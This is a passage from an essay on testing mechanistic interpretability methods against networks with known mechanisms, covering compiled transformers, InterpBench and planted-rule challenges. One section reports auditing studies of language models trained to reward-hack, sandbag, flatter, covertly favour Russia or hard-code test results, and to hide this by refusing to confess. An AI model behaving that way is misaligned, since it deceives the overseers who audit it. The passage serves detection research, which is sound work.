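| Mark (`is_x`) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output (`frac_prevs`) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates each operation into a piece of a transformer. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so Tracr uses one to mark the letters. Averaging combines information from different positions, so it becomes an attention head. Tracr arranges these pieces in layers, gives every variable its own place in the memory that the layers share, and writes out the weights. In this example the shared memory holds 14 numbers per position, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The transformer has four layers, but the first and last do nothing and are there only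 because the design alternates attention with feed-forward layers.

Suppose an investigator who hasn't seen the program proposes that the network keeps a running average. To get the fraction at position 4, it would multiply the fraction at position 3 by 3, add the new mark and divide by 4. This method gives the right output for every possible text, so no behavioural test could count against the proposal. But the program shows that the proposal is wrong, because the network averages the marks directly and never reads an earlier fraction. An intervention would show this too. Changing the stored fraction at position 3 from 1/3 to 1 would make a running average give 1 at position 4, but the compiled network would still give 1/2.

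Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program that sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller and uses the count to place that number. In the list 5, 2, 9, one number is smaller than 5, so 5 goes in second place. Someone who sorts cards by swapping neighbours might wrongly propose that the program does the same, but would still predict every sorted list correctly.

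Writing RASP programs is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 of them in *TracrBench*, along with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million weights. They had hoped that language models could write the programs, but the best one, a version of GPT-4, got only 57 of 101 right with five attempts at each, so they wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program by comparing its outputs with those of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, and later tested the compiled transformer on the same inputs. These behavioural tests only have to show that the program does the intended task, because the evidence about mechanism comes from the compiler, which built the weights from the program.

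Most weights in a compiled transformer are zero, and each variable is represented separately, whereas trained networks seem to spread many properties over the same units. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore warn that a method may succeed on compiled transformers and still fail on trained ones. They think a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure on compiled transformers would be evidence against the method. Their expectation seems too strong, since a method could depend on some statistical feature that trained weights have and compiled weights lack.

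### Training a network to follow a circuit

Training can produce more ordinary-looking weights while still fixing the mechanism in advance. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) chose a circuit, then trained a network until it matched that circuit under interchange interventions, which copy values from a donor run into a base run and are normally used as a test.

They assigned each variable *v* in the circuit to a set of components *S*, such as an attention head. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, then reduces three losses:

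$$L_{\text{match}}=\text{Loss}\bigl(A(x;\,v\leftarrow v(x')),\;N(x;\,h_S\leftarrow h_S(x'))\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}}=\text{Loss}\bigl(y,\;N(x;\,h_U\leftarrow h_U(x'))\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{behaviour}}=\text{Loss}\bigl(y,\;N(x)\bigr)$$

*N* is the network, *A* is the intended circuit, *x* is the base, *x′* is the donor, and *y* is the correct output for the base. Loss measures how far apart two outputs are. The matching loss is low when replacing a variable in the circuit has the same effect as replacing the corresponding components in the network. The behaviour loss keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes. For any component *U* that the circuit doesn't use, the strictness loss is low when replacing *U* makes no difference to the output. Gupta and colleagues added this loss to an earlier method.

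A small example shows why matching and accuracy are not enough. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2 using one component, *h*₁, but has two others that nobody assigned to the circuit:

$$h_1=3x,\qquad h_2=x,\qquad h_3=-x,\qquad y=h_1+h_2+h_3+2$$

The unassigned components cancel each other, so the network's output is always correct. When *x* is 1, it outputs 5. Copying *h*₁ from a run where *x* is 4 changes the output to 14, as it should in the intended circuit. But copying *h*₂ from that run changes the output to 8, although *h*₂ is supposed to be irrelevant. The strictness loss penalises this effect of *h*₂ on the output.

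Gupta and colleagues originally replaced one unassigned component at a time. A network with backups can pass that test, because when one unassigned component is replaced, another takes over. For their later models, they selected each unassigned component with 50% probability and replaced all the selected ones together. Single replacements expose components that cancel, like *h*₂ and *h*₃, and joint replacements expose backups, so the later test covers both.

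InterpBench contains 86 networks made in this way. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the published circuit for the indirect-object task. The networks have more attention heads than their programs need, so a method that searches for the circuit can pick the wrong heads.

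### How far to trust the answer key

A network with a specified mechanism is a useful test case only if it actually uses that mechanism. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every test intervention on a circuit component gave the predicted output and every one on other components left the output unchanged. They then measured how often replacing a single component's value with its value from another input changed the answer. In 11 of the 16 models, replacing any circuit component changed the answer nearly every time. Replacing a component outside the circuit almost never did, and the highest rate for any such component was 9%. Networks trained without the strictness loss, which penalizes changes in output caused by components outside the circuit, did much worse, and many of those components affected the output.

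Setting one component outside the circuit to its average value also had little effect, but setting one to zero sometimes had a large effect. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting the median outside component to zero changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers already regard setting values to zero as unreliable.

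One reason is that an outside component may supply a constant. Suppose the counting network for exclusive-or gets the 1 it subtracts from a separate unit, *c*, whose value is always 1:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-c),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

Copying *c* from another input never changes anything, because *c* is the same for every input, so the strictness loss would not penalize a circuit of *h*₁ and *h*₂ alone. But setting *c* to 0 changes the network's output for the input (0, 1) from 1 to −1. Whether *c* is part of the mechanism depends on whether supporting parts that never vary count, and whoever writes the answer key has to decide that before anyone can score an account against it.

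Replacing all the outside components at once is a harder test. When Gupta and colleagues set them to their averages, accuracy across the 16 models ranged from 0% to 100%. The model that scored 0% does the same task as the letter-counting program above. They counted an output as right only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Its accuracy rose to 84.1% when they allowed an error of 0.25, and to 98.9% when they allowed 0.5. The 98.9% is weak evidence of accuracy, because the right answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered one half would never be off by more than 0.5.

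Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the severity of the intervention, which can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Training may also contribute, since it only required these models to tolerate changes to one component outside the circuit at a time. In either case, the answer key is better evidence of what single components do than of whether the circuit could work alone.

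The key is also coarse, because it assigns variables to whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the training does not constrain how each one computes its variable. An investigator can therefore use the key to check a claim about which head holds the fraction of "x"s, but not a claim about how the head computes that fraction, even though the original Tracr program specified how.

### How methods for finding circuits scored

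Gupta and colleagues used InterpBench to test five automated circuit-finding methods against the known circuits in its 16 main models. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes connections that make little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can mask while keeping the output the same; one version masks whole components and the other masks connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output responds to small changes. EAP with integrated gradients averages several such estimates to make them more accurate.

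Each method can be set to include more or fewer connections, so Gupta and colleagues scored how it ranked the connections instead of scoring one final circuit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The table shows how often ACDC would score higher than each other method on randomly chosen models.

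| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 54% | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

ACDC was clearly better than EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing, and barely different from the other two. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but those circuits may have been unreliable references. When Gupta and colleagues examined the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, some heads outside the circuit affected the answer more than some heads inside it.

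EAP's poor result is harder to interpret. The InterpBench models had unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every test. This would put EAP, which relies on gradients, at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ability to find circuits, so it might not do as badly on ordinary networks.

These scores also don't measure the inference's error rate, which is how often a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs is wrong. A method that ranks connections well on average can still return a circuit with an important connection missing.

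### When a worse circuit gets a better score

Search methods usually rely on faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two already available circuits is also the better one. The tests covered ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models: identifying indirect objects, completing a year so that it is later than a given one, completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms. Each had a reference circuit, which was known by construction for the InterpBench models and came from earlier research for the language models.

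They gave every circuit two scores. The faithfulness score, *F*, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the whole model's when the values outside the circuit are replaced with values from another prompt (the donor), averages over many prompts, or zeros. The behaviour score, *Q*, is the percentage of the circuit's answers that match the whole model's on a separate set of prompts, always using donor values. For the task about years, *Q* instead measures how often the answer is a later year.

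Faithfulness *misranks* two circuits, B and W, if

$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B).$$

The compared circuits always had the same number of connections (or heads, for acronyms). Otherwise, a larger circuit might have scored better just because it kept more of the model.

The exclusive-or network with the constant unit shows how misranking can happen. We compare the circuit of *h*₁ and *h*₂ with an equally small one made of *h*₁ and *c*, setting everything outside each circuit to zero.

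| Input (*a*, *b*) | Whole network | *h*₁ and *h*₂ kept, *c* set to 0 | *h*₁ and *c* kept, *h*₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2 |

With zeros as the replacement values, the circuit without the cancelling unit is right on three inputs, and the circuit with it (*h*₁ and *h*₂) is right on only one. With donor values, the circuit with the cancelling unit is right for all 16 combinations of base and donor, and the circuit without it is right for 10. So the two kinds of replacement rank the circuits in opposite orders.

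Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a search method, by removing some connections from the reference circuits and adding the same number of others. With donor values, ranking the edited circuits by faithfulness put between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order on the language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Setting values to zero could produce far more errors, as on the task about years, where 53.4% of pairs were in the wrong order, no better than chance.

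They then compared circuits found by four search methods on the language-model tasks. Each method ran 30 times per task with different prompts and returned circuits the same size as the reference. The table shows how many pairs of circuits faithfulness misranked with each kind of replacement.

| Method | Donor values | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
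| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% for donor values matter most, because *F* and *Q* then use the same kind of replacement. But the losses were usually small. Among misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score averaged 0.9 to 2 percentage points lower in *Q*, depending on the method. *Q* came from 100 prompts with three donors each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a typical loss was about three to six answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues counted misrankings however small the difference in *Q*, and some probably reflect the particular prompts they drew. Two other common faithfulness scores did little better, misranking 16.4% and 17.6% of the pairs from all four methods combined, compared with 18.0% for the main score.

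Some edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness than an InterpBench reference circuit that reproduced the model's answers much better. When the replacement values were zeros, *F* and *Q* ranked the reference and an edited circuit differently in 539 of 1,769 comparisons, and in 364 of these the two circuits' *Q* differed by at least five points. Every reference had a *Q* above 97%, so no edited circuit could have exceeded one by five points. In all 364 cases, therefore, the edited circuit was clearly worse on *Q* but had the higher faithfulness score. On a task that swaps neighbouring numbers in a list, the average loss in *Q* was 61 points. With donor values there were only 50 disagreements, none with a *Q* difference of five points or more. The large disagreements are therefore mainly evidence against setting values to zero.

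Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. A component in the circuit still receives signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals can change what the component does, as setting *c* to zero changed *h*₂. To test this explanation, they restored some of the original outside signals in 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 they had misranked using donor values. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough.

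This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, though the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and might have found some reversals by luck. Geng and colleagues reduced that risk by requiring each reversal to also hold on new prompts. They also acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so a circuit that does better after restoration isn't necessarily closer to the mechanism.

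The more basic limitation is that *Q*, their standard for the better circuit, itself measures behaviour. It counts matching answers on new prompts while donor values replace the rest of the model. Their results show that matching answers can differ from matching the mechanism. On an InterpBench task that reverses a sequence, the answer key had a *Q* of 97.78%, while 30 circuits of the same size found by EAP with integrated gradients averaged 100%. Those circuits may contain the connections that matter most, since the key lists 177 connections and the simplest version of the same circuit has only 14, but *Q* can't show whether they do. For the Python task, the reference had a *Q* of only 34%, and three of the four search methods did better on average.

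Geng and colleagues state that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism. The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore measure how often two behavioural scores rank a pair of circuits differently. Both circuits in a misranked pair could fail to recover the mechanism, as could the higher-ranked circuit in a correctly ranked pair.

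## Checking the inference on networks with a planted rule revealed afterwards

Experimenters can also plant a rule or an aim in a network through ordinary training, and keep it secret until investigators have committed to an account of the network. Such a network is more like the networks people want to understand than a compiled network is, and the investigators can't adjust their account to fit the answer. But the experimenters know less about it than they would about a compiled network, because they did not choose its weights. They know what they trained it to do and can check how it behaves, but they don't know how it produces that behaviour.

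### Casper's two networks

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks and challenged others to find the program that had labelled the training data and explain how each network worked. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that researchers in the field had mostly picked their own networks and tasks, so they could pick ones that suited their methods.

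The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn describe their solution in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* (2023). In a layer of 200 units, they found 48 that responded to images resembling a particular picture of a 1, and 31 that responded to images resembling the same picture with black and white swapped. The other 121 did nothing useful. Their rule put an image in class 1 if it strongly resembled either picture, and in class 0 otherwise. It agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They then replaced the units' values with values from other images, chosen so that the network's labels should not change if their account was right. Between 93% and 94% of the labels stayed the same.

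Casper confirmed that they had found his rule, although he had written it differently. His program added up the differences in brightness between an image and the picture of the 1, pixel by pixel, and put images with a small or a large total in class 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had multiplied brightnesses instead. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the brightness of a pixel in the image, *c<sub>i</sub>* is its brightness in the picture of the 1, and every *c<sub>i</sub>* is either 0 or 1, then

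$$\sum_i |x_i-c_i| \;=\; \sum_i c_i \;-\; 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right)$$

The left side is Casper's total and the last sum is the solvers' measure of resemblance, so a small total means a strong resemblance. The two rules can differ only because the real picture contains some grey pixels. Anyone who scores explanations against an answer key has to recognise the same rule in different notation.

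Casper regretted one of his hints, the picture of the 1, because it let one person find the labelling rule by trying inputs on the network without studying its internals. Naming the planted rule correctly therefore doesn't show that someone understands the mechanism.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. Casper's program computed a score by adding 3 if *x*² was less than 200√*y*, subtracting 2 if *y*² was less than 600√*x*, and adding a number between −5 and 2 that depended on *x* in a repeating pattern. It then raised some very low scores, and output 0 if the final score was negative and 1 otherwise. For example, if *x* = 10 and *y* = 20, the score is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, so the output is 1.

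The network agreed with this program on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that it had not learned the program. On their account, it stores two values for each possible *x* and two for each possible *y*, and outputs 1 when

$$\alpha_1(x)+\alpha_2(y)>s \quad\text{and}\quad \beta_1(x)+\beta_2(y)>t$$

where *s* and *t* are fixed thresholds. They think the network arrived at these values by memorising the training examples and filling in the gaps. When they swapped internal values in every way that their account allowed, the network kept about 94% of its performance. They never found Casper's program, and argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk".

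If Casper had scored accounts only against his program, he would have marked Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrong. He would also have marked an account right if it guessed the program and claimed that the network runs it, though the network probably doesn't. The resulting error rate would have counted both cases incorrectly.

Revealing the program did not end the disagreement about the mechanism either. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*, written after the reveal, argues that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. If we lay out the correct answers in a grid with one row for each value of *x*, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s followed by 1s. On this account, the network recognises which pattern a row follows and roughly where the row changes. The main evidence is that four units from a layer of 1,024 reproduce 98.7% of the network's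 outputs when the others are set to zero. But the author chose those four deliberately, out of about 46 billion possible sets, and admits having no independent test of the account.

The two accounts differ on attention, where Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to find nothing interesting. Fixing all eight attention heads at their average pattern leaves 92.9% of the outputs unchanged. In the later analysis, leaving two of the heads free raised this to 98.9%, which suggests those two do something systematic. Casper's program can't show which account is better, because it describes how he labelled the data, not what the network does.

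Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series still running in 2026, reverses the challenge by giving solvers the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and having them find the network's algorithm. This is a question about mechanism, and because the lab trains the networks, knowing the task isn't enough to answer it.

### Hidden aims and habits

Other researchers have planted aims and habits in large language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing what the organisers had trained into it. The organisers had trained the model to aim for reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades its answers without doing what the grading was meant to encourage, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,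 2026).

With only four teams, the true success rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The game also had no harmless models, so we can't tell from it how often a team would report a hidden aim where there was none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game that included harmless decoys. The investigators classified only one model in five correctly at first, and two in five after the organisers let them train the models.

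People can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human investigators with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours included flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. Combining each behaviour with each planting method and each confession method gave 56 models.

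The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each model and each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the success rates.

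| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a helper model setting up the conversations | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of its answers, with a helper model choosing them | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

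The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

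Good evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right account. For the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Pushing models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

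These success rates can't be converted into an error rate for accounts, because wrong guesses weren't penalised. If each successful run contained one right guess out of ten, the best tool's 58.0% would mean only 5.8% of all guesses were right. Again, there were no harmless models. The answer key describes behaviour, so everything on it can show up in a model's outputs, which favours tools that work on outputs. The results are therefore weak evidence about which tools are best for finding mechanisms.

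### Pando's hidden decision trees

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, also scored whether investigators knew which inputs a network's decisions depended on. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, each to answer one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input describes the case in ten named fields, which for a car include price, colour, horsepower and drivetrain (which wheels the engine turns).

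The answer depends on a hidden decision tree, a rule that checks one field at a time, with each result determining the next check. The simplest trees use one field: the answer is yes if the car gets at most 32 miles per gallon. The largest use four fields and contain 15 checks, because each result leads to a different next check. Zhong and colleagues generated a new tree for every network, trained the network on 100,000 examples, and kept it only if it matched its tree on more than 95% of new cases.

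They also taught a third of the networks to give the true reason after each answer, such as "yes, because logging = Off". They taught another third to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest were not trained to explain their answers and usually gave no useful reason when asked.

This addresses a problem in earlier comparisons of interpretability tools. If an investigator could have learned the rule by asking the network, success with a tool doesn't show that the tool read anything from the internals. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

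$$\text{gain in best possible accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output *W* gives about the network's answer *Y* to a new case *X*, beyond what the labelled examples *D* and the network's explanation *V* provide. If the tool adds nothing, *I* is zero and so is the gain. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies to an ideal investigator. A real one might also gain from a tool that repeats what the examples already show in a more usable form.

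The investigators were again language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the network's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 further cases. The *held-out accuracy* is the share of those 90 cases where GPT-4.1's answer matched the network's.

The *field score* compares the fields named in the rule with those that matter to the network's answer. In one example, the hidden tree used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and the investigator's rule was to say yes only to white cars with front-wheel drive. All the fields it named were right (a precision of 1), but it named only two of the three that mattered (a recall of 2/3). The field score, known as F1, combines the two:

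$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times1\times\frac23}{1+\frac23}=0.8$$

The rule's held-out accuracy was 75%. The table gives the average of each score, in percent, for the three kinds of network. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points.

| Given besides the ten examples | Accuracy: no explanation | Accuracy: true | Accuracy: false | Field score: no explanation | Field score: true | Field score: false |
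|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| The network's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |

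When the networks' explanations of themselves were truthful, accepting them worked best. When the explanations were false or absent, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points over using the examples alone. Relevance patching, which modifies the gradient calculation, was the better of the two. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

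Gradient-based scores helped because they were higher for fields that affected the decision. In a subset of the car networks, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% of the variation in plain gradients' scores. For the logit lens, which reads a network's middle layers as though they were its final prediction, the figure was 2%, and the scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Sparse autoencoders had a similar weakness, since a feature for BMWs is active whenever the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. Hu and colleagues stressed this difference between information a network represents and information it uses.

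A gain of 3 to 5 points is modest, and another comparison in Pando makes it look smaller. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that assumes the rule is a decision tree and uses no information from inside the network. It generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit all ten examples, and predicts answers by taking a vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1% for networks without explanations and 78.5% for networks with false ones, the latter only 0.2 points below relevance patching. For predicting answers, knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore helped nearly as much as the best tool for reading the internals. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying the fields, scoring 78.4% against the program's 68.0% for networks without explanations.

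### Predicting well while naming the wrong fields

Pando's two scores could show how often an investigator predicts a network's answers well but is wrong about which fields the answers depend on. Zhong and colleagues do not report this, and readers can't work it out from the paper's averages because accuracy and field scores are averaged separately. Suppose four investigators have accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60% and 60%, and two of them have field scores of 100% and the other two 40%. The averages are 75% and 70% whether the investigators with 90% accuracy have the field scores of 100% or those of 40%.

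A more detailed breakdown allows some limits. The table is for relevance patching on networks without explanations.

| Fields in the hidden rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 93.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 85.7% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 80.8% | 46.2% |

With one-field rules, the investigator named the right field every time. When it had only the ten examples, it named the right field for 95% of networks, so it could have predicted well while missing the only field that mattered for at most 5% of them. With two-field rules, a recall of 90% means that the investigator missed at least one field in 10% to 20% of networks, and its predictions for those networks could have been good or bad.

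The design also makes the most serious version of this mistake nearly impossible. Zhong and colleagues drew each numerical field evenly from its range. If they also drew the fields independently, a rule that named only irrelevant fields should match at most about 60% of answers, because the trees give their more common answer at most 60% of the time. Real inputs are often correlated. The genetic variants in D'Amour and colleagues' eye-pressure models occurred together, so a model could predict well from any of several. In Pando, good predictions require at least some of the right fields, and the likely errors are leaving one out or adding one that doesn't matter.

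Conversely, an investigator can name every field correctly and still predict badly. With four-field rules, relevance patching raised the field score by 22.7 points over the examples alone but accuracy by only 3.6, probably because ten examples are too few to work out the thresholds for up to 15 questions. Zhong and colleagues have released the networks and code, so others could rerun the investigators and count how often one does well on one score and badly on the other.

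### A known rule and an unknown mechanism

Even that count would measure errors about which input fields matter, not errors about the mechanism. In Pando, a field matters if changing it alone changes the answer more than 1% of the time. Someone could establish this by querying the network enough times, without looking inside it, and two networks that give the same answer to every input must depend on the same fields by this definition.

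Zhong and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their networks store decision trees. A network could compute even a simple rule in several ways. Let *a* be 1 if a car has front-wheel drive and *b* be 1 if it is white, with each 0 otherwise, and suppose the planted rule is to say yes only when both are 1. The network could follow the tree, checking *b* only if *a* is 1. It could also check *b* first, or add the two and say yes if *a* + *b* is more than 1.5, without checking them in order. All three methods give the same answers for the four possible inputs and depend on the same two fields. An investigator who proposed "it checks the drivetrain, then the colour" would therefore get perfect scores on both of Pando's measures whichever method the network used.

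The problem in Casper's second challenge was different, because the network apparently never learned the rule. More thorough training might solve that problem, but a network that follows its rule perfectly can still compute it in any of these ways. The table sorts the studies by what their answer keys describe, and for each key gives an example of a false account that it would expose and one that it wouldn't.

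| Study | What the answer key describes | False account it exposes | False account it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game; Sheshadri and colleagues | An aim or a behaviour | "It flatters users", about a model that promotes itself | A wrong explanation of what inside the model produces the self-promotion |
| Zhong and colleagues | Answers and the inputs they depend on | "It goes by price", about a network that ignores price | "It checks drivetrain before colour", about a network that adds |
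| Casper | The program that labelled the training data | The wrong program | "It runs the program", about a network that memorised its answers |

Unlike the keys for compiled networks, none of these keys describes a network's internal steps. Casper asked for an explanation of the mechanism as well as the program, but he had no answer to compare it with, so he had to judge Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanations by the interventions they ran and by how well the explanations fit the network's outputs. Investigators have the same kind of evidence when nobody has planted a rule.

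## Designing a study that measures how often the inference misleads

Investigators in the planted-rule studies committed to an account before they saw the answer, but the answer keys didn't describe the networks' internal steps. Compiled networks come with keys that do, but researchers have mostly used these networks to compare automated search methods. To measure how often a successful account is wrong, a study needs both investigators who commit to an account in advance and a key that describes the internal steps. Networks that add two numbers from 00 to 99 are a convenient example, because experimenters could build some that carry and others that estimate the sum and match its last digit.

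### Deciding what counts as success

The experimenters have to define success before anyone proposes an account, for example as predicting at least 95% of a network's answers to 1,000 problems. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that a researcher whose claim misses a threshold set in advance can't quietly swap it for a weaker claim. The experimenters should also draw the problems after the investigators have registered the account. He et al. used a similar rule when they tested circuits. They counted only evidence gathered after their search had proposed a candidate, which kept the test valid however long the search had been.

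If an adder never makes mistakes, every account that describes a correct method will pass this test, so the experimenters also need a harder one. They could follow the example of *Unsatz* (2026), in which AI agents buy experiments in a simulated world, such as an ecology, and submit a program that should behave like it. The hidden tests include unfamiliar starting conditions, interventions that the agents could not buy, and runs several times longer than usual, because a program with the wrong structure can fit the purchased data closely and still fail these tests. For the adders, the harder test could add noise to a middle layer, which should cause carrying adders to make different errors from estimating adders.

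Recording both kinds of success would also test the claim, made by some realists, that only novel predictions count as success. If accounts that pass the harder test are wrong less often, that would support the claim, at least for these networks.

### Choosing the networks

The most informative networks are twins, here a carrying adder and an estimating adder that give the same answer to all 10,000 problems. The experimenters could build them by the method of Gupta and colleagues, who trained networks until interventions on their components had the effects expected from a chosen circuit. The experimenters then toss a coin to decide which twin the investigators receive. The estimating adder might give its answer a lower probability when its estimate is far off, and investigators who saw those probabilities could tell the twins apart. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to show only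 the answers or train the twins to assign the same probabilities.

Twins also let the experimenters check that the mechanism is hidden from the investigators. Investigators who see only identical behaviour can only guess which twin they have. With 20 pairs, they should be right about ten times, and would be right 15 or more times by luck only about 2% of the time. If they do that well, something other than the answers is probably revealing the mechanism.

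A study that used only twins, meaning networks that behave almost identically but work differently inside, could exaggerate how often the inference misleads, because nobody knows how often a trained network has a twin. The experimenters should therefore also include networks whose mistakes reveal their mechanisms, and report the results for twins separately.

Researchers should also build the networks in several ways, because of what Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues found in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). Szablewski's team gave each small language model one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, and used seven training methods for each habit. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to discover the habits with tools that read or change activations.

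How well the tools worked depended heavily on the training method, even though the behaviour was nearly the same. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right habit 41.1% of the time for models the researchers had trained directly, but 16.3% of the time for models that had learned the habit by imitating those models' outputs. The ranking of training methods also changed from one habit to another. An error rate measured on networks trained one way could therefore be very different from the rate for networks trained another way.

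Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that experimenters should check that the planted behaviour is present, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its outputs and activations look natural. Otherwise, investigators may find the planted behaviour by noticing that the model is damaged.

### Null networks and positive controls

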